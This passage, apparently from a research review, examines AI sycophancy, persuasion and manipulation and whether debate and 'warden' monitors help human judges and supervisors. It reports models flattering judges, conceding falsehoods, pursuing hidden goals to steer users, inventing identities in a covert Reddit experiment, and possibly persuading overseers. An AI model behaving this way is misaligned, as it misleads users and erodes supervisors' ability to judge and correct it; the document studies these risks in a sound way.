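In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to this stated willingness, since nobody tracked whether participants came back. Changing the tone from warm to machine-like did not affect people's judgements of the conflict, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

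*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. The researchers recorded participants' views on subjects such as gun control, and how certain they were of those views, before randomly assigning them to conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views and too much confidence in them. The researchers concluded that people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" could create echo chambers (quoted in PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). People who don't notice sycophancy won't mark an answer down for it.

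These results make sycophancy hard to separate from persuasion, because a model that starts by agreeing with someone can still push them further in the direction they were leaning. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy among 15 strategies of manipulation. In 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a simulated user, sycophantic feedback was one of the three most common strategies. But it was only weakly linked to the simulated user's loss of independent judgement. Its correlation with the user's resistance was −0.33, compared with −0.81 for emotional blackmail. GPT-4o played the user and also scored the conversations, so these figures may be weak evidence about real people.

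### Debaters who flatter the judge

Sharma and colleagues listed debate among the possible remedies for sycophancy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents debate as the last of several steps. Raters who struggle to assess an answer can first read an AI critique of it. Such critiques have helped people find more bugs in code. If raters can't tell whether the critique is accurate, a second model can argue against it. The hope is that raters will stop rewarding flattery once an opponent can expose it.

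It is reasonable to hope that plain compliments will cancel out in a debate. Both debaters can call the judge perceptive, and if this makes each of them equally more persuasive, the gap between them stays the same, although the first to stop would be at a disadvantage. Either debater can also tell the judge that the other is using flattery.

Agreeing with the judge's beliefs is different, because it helps only the side whose answer the judge already favours. When experimenters assign the sides, one debater has to argue for the unwelcome answer, but debaters who choose their own answers may both choose the one the judge favours. The judge in the earlier example gives the true answer a 10% chance, which rises to 31% when arguments multiply its odds by four. Suppose that final probability is the honest debater's chance of winning. If both debaters defend the judge's favoured answer, each wins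 half the time, so a debater who switches to the true answer lowers their chance of winning from 50% to 31%. Honesty is the better choice only if arguments multiply the odds by more than nine. A factor of 16, for example, gives the honest debater a 64% chance.

An opponent therefore removes the reward for this kind of flattery only when the truth can already overcome the judge's belief. The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues on debaters' own beliefs gives some reason to worry, because models that learned the judge's outlook before choosing a side tended to choose the side that suited the judge rather than the one they had said they believed. The COVID-19 debates showed no visible harm from telling debaters the judge's beliefs, but those debaters could not choose their side.

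Kenton and colleagues kept the two debaters from agreeing by rewarding their critic only for votes against the solution. This ensures that the judge hears an objection, but either side can still exploit weaknesses such as the judge's bias toward longer arguments. Debaters who openly argue for a side might also flatter less effectively than a trusted assistant, if Cheng and colleagues' finding about advisers who seem objective carries over to debate. Nobody seems to have tested this.

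### Debaters who give in to each other

A debater can also be sycophantic towards its opponent. Yao and colleagues found that trained models often abandon an answer when a user objects to it, and in a debate the objection comes from the other debater. If the debater with the right answer concedes, the judge sees two models agreeing on a falsehood and has less reason to doubt it than after hearing one consultant. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions but withdraws half of its objections when the solver disagrees, the judge is left with objections to only 40% of wrong solutions.

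Rewarding the critic for winning discourages this, as the DeepMind experiment showed. But its critics also stopped conceding when the solution was correct, and if a critic always objects, its objections don't help the judge tell whether a solution is correct. A simpler precaution is to let the critic speak once and never show it the reply. Elasky and colleagues found that judges did about as well with the critic's opening statement as with the full exchange, so this may reduce judges' accuracy only slightly when the models haven't been trained to debate.

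### Judges who give in

A model judge has usually had the same kinds of training as the debaters, so it may also yield to whoever presses it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in seven models, though the pressure came from a simulated user rather than two debaters. The study used questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. The user insisted on a wrong answer to the questions the model got right, and on the right answer to those it got wrong. The user would disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook, but never gave an argument.

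A good judge should give way more often when the user is right. Basta and colleagues separated this ability from a general readiness to give way, using two measures from signal detection theory, the study of decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling right users from wrong ones, and a negative c means it gives way easily. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of zero. One that gives way to 95% and 48% tells them apart almost equally well, with nearly the same d′, but gives way much more easily, with a c of about −0.8.

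| Models | Gave way to a wrong user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-6 models | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Three Ministral models | 53% to 81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

Stronger wording from users did little to persuade the models, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Citations worked better, making five of the seven models more likely to give way. They also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

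Of these two weaknesses, an opponent should help with a judge's tendency to give way easily. Both debaters will influence such a judge, and if they do so equally, the effects cancel, leaving the judge's ability to tell which side is right. For a choice between two options, signal detection theory then predicts an accuracy of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The GPT-6 models' scores would correspond to an accuracy of 86% to 90%, and a d′ of 0.9 to about 74%. These idealised figures come from a task without arguments, and they assume that the judge has no favourite and isn't swayed by who speaks last. Invented citations would still do damage because they lower d′, which is another reason to have software check the quotations that debaters use.

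Telling a judge to stand firm is a poor remedy for sycophancy. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if a fact or argument held up on re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut how often Llama gave way to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted correct challenges from 99% to 38%. A judge with this instruction would resist bluffing critics but also reject many valid objections.

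A rule that depends on something the model can check seems to work better. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had given up almost every correct answer under pressure, never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations, and neither did four other models. All five still carried out at least 98% of the legitimate requests. A debate judge rarely has such a clear signal, but on programming tasks, running a test that the critic proposes could provide one.

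## Whether being out-argued threatens epistemic autonomy

A judge who drops a correct answer because someone keeps repeating a demand has not weighed any reasons. When a person changes their mind after fifteen minutes of relevant facts, it is less clear what, if anything, has gone wrong. In the experiments on political opinions, participants heard reasons from AI and responded to them. Whether this threatens their epistemic autonomy depends on what that autonomy requires, which philosophers disagree about.

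### What epistemic autonomy requires

On the simplest account, autonomous thinkers work things out without help. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini associates this view with Elizabeth Fricker and contrasts it with two others. Linda Zagzebski holds that people are autonomous when they govern their beliefs through conscientious reflection. Tanesini herself holds that they are autonomous when they can answer for their beliefs, which means forming, keeping and revising them in light of their own reasons.

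Self-reliance is too demanding a standard for epistemic autonomy. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* points out that it is hard to see how anyone could have formed their beliefs about science, history or current events without trusting other people. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not self-reliant, but she can still justify her belief if she can say that the doctor has been right before and that a second doctor agreed. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* accordingly treats autonomy as relying on one's own thinking to an appropriate degree. Kawall's *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (2024) extends autonomy to choosing which questions to pursue and which methods to use.

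None of these accounts treats it as a loss of autonomy when someone gives up a belief because they have understood a better argument. The problem arises when someone gives up a belief even though they can't tell whether the argument is better and have no particular reason to trust the speaker.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation much as Jones and Bergen do, but they also count misrepresenting information as manipulation when it is likely to damage people's decision-making. Manipulation therefore does harm through its process, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion does no harm of this kind, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, someone might have excellent reasons to give a child a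 nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

This leaves open what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle reviews the main answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), and each misses obvious cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging, which the target will almost certainly notice. Defining it as trickery may exclude peer pressure, and defining it as pressure excludes quiet deception. Some philosophers combine the accounts, and others doubt that any definition will work.

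AI complicates the question of intent. A system that tries many messages and keeps the most effective ones may settle on some that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them, even though no human did. Noggle's survey includes one answer from Michael Klenk, who argues that manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their methods reveal good reasons. This fits training for approval fairly well, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons were good.

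The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. Noggle reports her argument that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't want to be rid of all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Noggle replies that false beliefs make people worse at reaching the goals they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense. The reply seems right for the cases that matter here, because a supervisor who approves a flawed system has made a choice other than the one they intended.

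### More claims than anyone can weigh

In the contest with expert humans, the AI made 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims at that rate while also reading the rest of each message and typing replies.

The obvious reply is that people need information to decide well, so giving them more of it seems to help them. Noggle notes that influences that merely inform people are the least suspicious kind. A voter who learns ten relevant facts about a housing policy is better placed to judge it than one who knows none.

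This holds only if the facts are true and fairly chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues found a 30% error rate in the most persuasive settings. At that rate, about 11 of 37 claims would be false, and listeners are poor at spotting false claims. El-Sayed and colleagues count cherry-picking as a way of manipulating a choice, even though it needs no false claims. They also argue that giving reasons in technical language the listener can't follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A list too long to assess seems close to the same thing, because the listener can respond only to how impressive it looks.

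A plain, factual style does not protect listeners either. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) suggests that the dispassionate tone of commercial chatbots may have the opposite of its intended effect when people ask about changing religion, since AI persuades partly through information that seems objective. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses looks more promising, since it gave listeners more time to consider each claim and removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

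### Depending on AI for answers

The habit of asking AI for answers may threaten epistemic autonomy more than persuasion in a single conversation does. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. The user receives a finished answer that shows no doubt or conflict, and feels they understand without having judged anything themselves. "When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith" cites studies in which people relied on AI advice about legal or financial decisions even when it contradicted what they already knew.

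Defenders of relying on chatbots can say that people have always depended on experts, and that the alternative is often worse. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, a page about research by J. Adam Carter and Neil Levy, mentions the risks of "doing your own research" on vaccines or climate change instead of trusting experts. If a chatbot is more reliable than its user on some subject, deferring to it will usually bring the user closer to the truth.

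Trust in experts rests on safeguards that a chatbot's user often lacks. A cardiologist is licensed, works in a limited field, and has colleagues who would object to a bad treatment. A chatbot answers questions about hearts, leases and scripture with the same fluency, so a user who gets good answers on one subject has little warning that it may fail on another. Long use makes this worse because, as El-Sayed and colleagues observe, the chatbot can then persuade the user in steps too small to notice. On Kawall's broad view of autonomy, a person also loses some autonomy if the chatbot comes to determine which questions they ask.

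People can depend on an AI system and remain autonomous if they have evidence of how reliable it is on the subject. They could get that evidence for many everyday questions by checking a sample of its answers. If the questions are beyond their competence, they would need someone else to check the answers and publish the results.

### Who controls the persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that contests now decided by human reasoning and skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. For example, a campaign with the best model might beat a rival that has the stronger case.

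Wide access to persuasive models is the natural remedy, because neither campaign gains much from a good persuader if both have one. Developers already sell capable models to anyone, and people with modest resources can train free ones to persuade. But wide access helps individual voters only if they hear from both campaigns, and people don't usually ask the other side's chatbot for a reply. It also helps fraudsters, who can succeed by persuading only a few people.

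It also does not address the assistants people use every day. According to the same paper, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. If one of these chatbots had 100 million users and leaned slightly on some issue, enough to change the mind of one user in 200, it would sway half a million people without a campaign or an advertisement. Rival assistants with different leans would reduce the risk that everyone's views shift the same way, though each user might still use only one of them.

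### Supervisors who lose the argument

The people who audit an AI also hear its arguments, and a model with aims of its own would have reason to persuade them. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if persuasive systems then damage the process by which people reflect on what they want. Nobody could reliably notice that damage, because they would be judging it with the same damaged process.

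Debate is meant to address this worry. It fixes the question in advance, supplies an opponent, and can limit the length of arguments and verify quotations. A judge who follows the procedure can answer for the verdict in Tanesini's sense without understanding every step, just as a nurse can answer for a temperature reading without knowing how the thermometer works. But the nurse can do so because someone tested the thermometer, and the judge needs a similar record of how reliable debate has been on comparable questions. That record is hard to obtain for questions that no human can answer.

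The procedure also covers only the formal verdict. A supervisor may spend the rest of the day working with the same model as an assistant, perhaps asking its advice on how to run the debates, with no opponent to challenge its answers.

### When to ignore a good argument

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a blunter form of protection in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

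Scott Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky's pseudohistory after reading other cranks, not after reading better arguments. He found the other cranks about as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. He calls this refusal to be moved by arguments one can't assess "epistemic learned helplessness" and recommends it to most people most of the time. He defends it with probability theory, arguing that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, hearing a convincing argument shouldn't change one's beliefs.

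Alexander's experience is uncomfortable for debate because he had what a debate judge has, a skilled case on each side and several rounds of reply, and his opinion still followed the last thing he read. It also gives judges a rule, which is to give being convinced only as much weight as the record of past debates supports. Suppose that in past debates on similar questions, judges who began undecided ended up right 76% of the time. Being convinced by one side is then evidence of about three to one in its favour. A judge who began 80% sure of the other side, at odds of four to one, should still favour that other side, but only at about 56%. If past judges were right only 50% of the time, arguing for the truth gave debaters no advantage, and the judge should follow Alexander's policy and ignore the debate.

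His solution also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A model would defend four incompatible answers to the same question, each before a different judge. If judges accept 90% of the answers, they accept 3.6 out of four on average. At most one of the four can be true, so at least 72% of the acceptances are mistakes.

Alexander admits that the policy has drawbacks. People who never learn to distrust clever arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Alexander could also rely on the consensus of archaeologists, while a judge ruling on a new proof or an unfamiliar piece of code may have no consensus to rely on, only a default such as withholding approval, which is tolerable when waiting does little harm.

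### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Refusing to listen protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander notes that in some circles even "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, so people there would resist hearing it too. The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from Thomas Costello and colleagues, whose chatbot persuaded people to doubt conspiracy theories they believed. This looks like a gain for autonomy, because people revised their views after hearing evidence against them, perhaps with patient answers to their particular points for the first time.

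Later work, however, suggests that AI can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. "AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue" cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as well as research in which it persuaded people to reject them. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude moved people at least as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones. If a listener would have followed the chatbot in either direction, the correction of a false belief depends more on whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions than on the listener's judgement.

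The two conversations still differ. One that relies on accurate facts leaves a person with reasons that hold up when checked and that they can repeat to a sceptical friend. Promoting a conspiracy theory generally requires inventing or distorting something, which makes it manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

A chatbot that uses tricks to end a false belief is a harder case. Noggle gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more options and makes her better at examining her own views. Her autonomy grows overall, but it would still have been better to persuade her honestly. The same seems true when a chatbot uses tricks to end someone's belief in a conspiracy theory. A public-health body that wants to use such chatbots should care about how they change minds, and should publish the chatbots' instructions so people can see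 what the conversation is for.

### Persuasion without consent

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView had asked for their views to be challenged, but they had agreed to argument from other members, and University of Zurich researchers secretly had AI argue with them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the team's accounts posted between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model ranked them to select the best. Under one of the three experimental conditions, other models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The team had told the AI not to give priority to ethical considerations.

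The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 43% of the comments the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience. A language model has none of these, so every such claim was false. This matters even where the argument was otherwise sound, because readers reasonably give more weight to a trauma counsellor's account of how victims behave than to a stranger's opinion, and here the counsellor's experience was invented. Readers also didn't know that the other party was a machine that had read their history, which might have made them more careful.

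An "AI" label would have ended the deception about who was speaking, but users still wouldn't have known about the profiling, or that the reply they were reading had been chosen over 15 others. Jaidka and Ahmed make the related point that disclosure alone can't address how such systems manufacture credibility.

### A judge who agreed to be persuaded

Debate judges have one advantage over those Reddit users, because they know that they are listening to AI and that each debater wants to win. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people choose to be persuaded for their own purposes, for example by a weight-loss coach, and Noggle notes that misdirection may not be wrong at all in a game whose players expect it. If manipulation means hidden influence, debate involves less of it than an ordinary chat with a model that has an undisclosed aim.

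However, agreeing to a procedure doesn't make people better at seeing through it. A debater assigned the false answer presents bad reasons as good ones, which is manipulation on the trickery account even if the judge was warned. A magician's audience expects a trick and is still fooled. Agreeing to the debate therefore gives the judge more control over whether they are influenced, and by whom, but not necessarily over what they end up believing.

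How much a judge's control over the process protects their autonomy depends on the circumstances. Paid raters usually have no say in the procedure, because the developer chooses it. Judges can't give informed consent if they don't know how often debates on such questions mislead people, and they can't withhold assent if they must always pick a winner. A judge who agrees to be persuaded about whether a drug is safe also hasn't agreed to come away with a warmer view of its manufacturer, the side effect that worries Holland and colleagues. People who live with the consequences of the verdict haven't consented to the procedure at all.

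A developer could fix most of these faults by publishing error rates and letting judges answer "I can't tell". An ordinary user could have some of the same protection if a second system watched the conversation on their behalf.

### Warnings during the conversation

Two trials in 2026 tested this idea. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to discuss with an AI, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, for instance to sell the fund with the high broker's fee. Half the conditions included a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could send the user private advice but couldn't block anything.

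People made the choice the AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was largest for investments (45 percentage points) and smallest for hiring (19 points, which could be due to chance). The study had no group that decided without an AI, so some of the 30.4% may have preferred that option anyway.

The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. If rejecting good advice is as bad as being manipulated, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is adversarial. If being manipulated is ten times as bad, one in 40 is enough. These figures probably overstate the harm from false alarms, because users who refused an honest request for access to a folder typically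 offered the specific files instead.

In simulations where AI models played the user, a warden no more capable than the user cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, while one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. This suggests that a weak model can help against a stronger one, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But the adversaries had not trained against wardens, and experience with fixed judges suggests that adversaries who did would find the wardens' blind spots.

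Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed warnings on 488 Americans. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, and it tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked manipulative replies, and participants could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with warnings moved 3.3.

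The warnings were accurate because they came from the AI's own plan, in which it recorded its tactic and motive before writing each reply. A real manipulator would not supply that. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation, and the researchers had similar trouble identifying it in practice. The warden saw only the conversation and still helped, perhaps because it could give useful advice about the decision without naming the right tactic. Its false alarms are what one would expect if manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion.

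Users who were warned about the manipulation didn't always resist it. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Warnings lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface with such warnings could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a system they should leave.

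Neither trial shows that warned users reasoned better. They may have examined the advice more closely or simply deferred to the machine that warned them. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and some rejected good advice because of it. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by giving people deliberately mistaken warnings and measuring how many they reject.

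## Which tests would show whether persuasion helps or harms

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation by having them talk to people who hear no other side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, personal finance and health.

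### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two food supplements they preferred. A third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive anyone or make things up with the other half. Afterwards participants rated their view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on an investment. They learned at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious.

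Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately. *Propensity* is how often Gemini uses manipulative tactics. To measure it, they had another model search Gemini's replies about public policy for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. *Efficacy* is how often people change their views or act as Gemini encourages them to, compared with people who read the cards.

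Gemini's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently match its success at changing people's views. It used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On finance, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. On health, it was better at reversing people's views, while the goal-only version strengthened existing views less often than the cards did.

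Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting. But counting manipulative phrases would give a developer a poor estimate of how many people a model would sway, and measuring only changed minds would miss failed attempts at manipulation.

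People in India also responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that hires raters in one country should therefore be cautious about relying on tests from another.

The experiments are limited as evidence about debate because nobody argued against Gemini and the questions had no correct answers. The efficacy measure also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, so it can show that a model is persuasive but not whether its persuasiveness leads people towards the truth.

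In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far newly released models could shift the opinions of other models, rather than of people. They also offer a training method that reduced the shift by up to 62%. A smaller shift makes a model a better judge only if it still changes its mind when the argument is right.

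### How developers and the EU classify persuasion

In October 2023, OpenAI planned to track persuasion as a frontier risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and limited tracking to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its ban on using its products for political manipulation and its investigations of influence operations.

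Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its own usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the company's secondary list of risks to research. That list includes related abilities, such as undermining safeguards through deception and carrying out long attacks that involve tricking people.

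In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with election interference as an example. It sets tiers of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The company was preparing another version of its main framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the classification may change again.

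Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, explains that such a level marks the point where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes its manipulation level as exploratory. The company does test for manipulation before release, and the experiments on Gemini 3 Pro expand on results it published with that model.

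The EU's AI Act is narrower. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The voluntary code of practice under the Act also defines manipulation mainly by its results. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should count attempts too, because they can observe a model's behaviour before release but can only guess at the eventual harm.

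OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, whose harm depends on how many people they reach, but less sense for a model whose own raters have to read what it writes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, beside weapons and cyberattacks, which fits a person using a model for fraud better than a model misleading its supervisors. None of the checks described here would show a developer whether an opposing debater would help.

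### Measuring whether honesty pays

To compare procedures with and without an opponent, researchers need a measure that works for both. Judge accuracy is flawed because a judge who believes everything can still score well, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be more than 90% accurate without supervising anything.

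They propose the *agent score difference*, which compares what a model gains by arguing for the truth with what it gains by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it. In a separate run, the same model argues for the false answer, and p_false is the probability the judge then assigns to that answer. The two needn't add up to 1. The logarithms are natural.

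| Invented example | p_true | p_false | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

In the consultancy example, the model is quite persuasive when it tells the truth but nearly as persuasive when it lies, so it has little incentive to be honest. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater is being scored, so the two probabilities do add up to 1 and the measure gives the same information as the judge's accuracy.

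Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version of the score without logarithms, equal to twice the gap between the two probabilities. A judge who ignored the model scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument scored 1.23. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. For this judge, debate was only a little better than ignoring the model, and questioning a lone persuader was much worse.

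The measure assumes that a model told to lie will lie about as well as a model that lies without being told to. Rare disasters can also have little effect on an average, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well. A procedure that rewards honesty on 999 of 1,000 questions may still be unsafe if the exception is a question about code that lets a model escape.

### Five experiments that would separate the positions

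The table sets out what each side should expect if it is right.

| What to measure | If persuasiveness is mainly a risk | If an opponent makes persuasiveness useful |
|---|---|---|
| Truth advantage as debaters grow stronger | Stays flat or shrinks | Grows |
| Judges who start with the right answer | Stronger debaters turn more of them | Stronger debaters turn fewer of them and correct more of the others |
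| Verdicts several weeks later | Right and wrong verdicts fade equally | Right verdicts last longer |
| Debate-trained models arguing alone | Gain at least as much when wrong as when right | Gain more when right |
| Questions answered only afterwards | Judges grow more confident but do no better than by accepting the model's own answer | Judges do better than by accepting the model's own answer |

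Those who think the outcome depends on the setting would expect results to match the right-hand column when judges can check the decisive point and the left-hand column when they can't. Each experiment should therefore include both kinds of question.

**Truth advantage.** The best evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive comes from models released by early 2024. A later study with model judges found that debaters' strength hardly affected accuracy. A new experiment would use current frontier models at several levels of ability, with people as judges. To separate knowledge from eloquence, researchers could keep the underlying model the same and vary how strongly they select its arguments for persuasiveness, then vary the model and keep the selection the same. They would need to keep speeches the same length, since AI seems to persuade people partly by making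 more claims. If accuracy rises only with the model's knowledge, developers have no reason to pursue persuasiveness for its own sake.

**Judges who start out right.** Two debate procedures can produce the same final accuracy while misleading different numbers of judges. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer. One procedure corrects 20 of the other 40 but misleads 10 of the 60. Another corrects 12 and misleads only two. Both end with 70 correct judges. If the same rates held for 100 experts, 90 of whom started out right, the first procedure would lower the number of correct judges to 80, while the second would leave it at 90.

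Carro and colleagues' design, in which half the judges started with a true belief and half with a false one, would suit this experiment. Another group should answer twice without reading anything, since some people change their answers when asked again.

Researchers could ask judges the same question a month after the verdict, without the transcript, and have them explain their answer. Judges have learned something about the question if they remember the deciding evidence, but not if they remember only that a debater seemed impressive. In the experiments on political opinions, most of AI's effect had disappeared months later. Such fading hardly matters for training a model, because the reward depends on the verdict the judge gives at the time, but it matters for a supervisor who has to defend a decision to release a system.

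To test how debate-trained models persuade people without an opponent, researchers would train one copy of a model on a judge's approval, a second through debate and a third on correct answers. Each copy would then argue alone for right and wrong answers, and the researchers would count its manipulative tactics, as the Gemini study did. The important comparison is with the copy trained on approval, because developers would probably use that method instead of debate. Researchers should also test the debate-trained copy with both its solver's and its critic's instructions, since critics have learned to bluff in training.

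Debaters could argue about questions that can only be answered later, such as whether a drug trial will succeed, whether a published experiment will replicate, or whether a new proof will pass a computer check. The researchers would record the judges' verdicts before anyone knew the answers. No debater could have memorised the answers in training, and nobody could choose questions on which debate was sure to look good.

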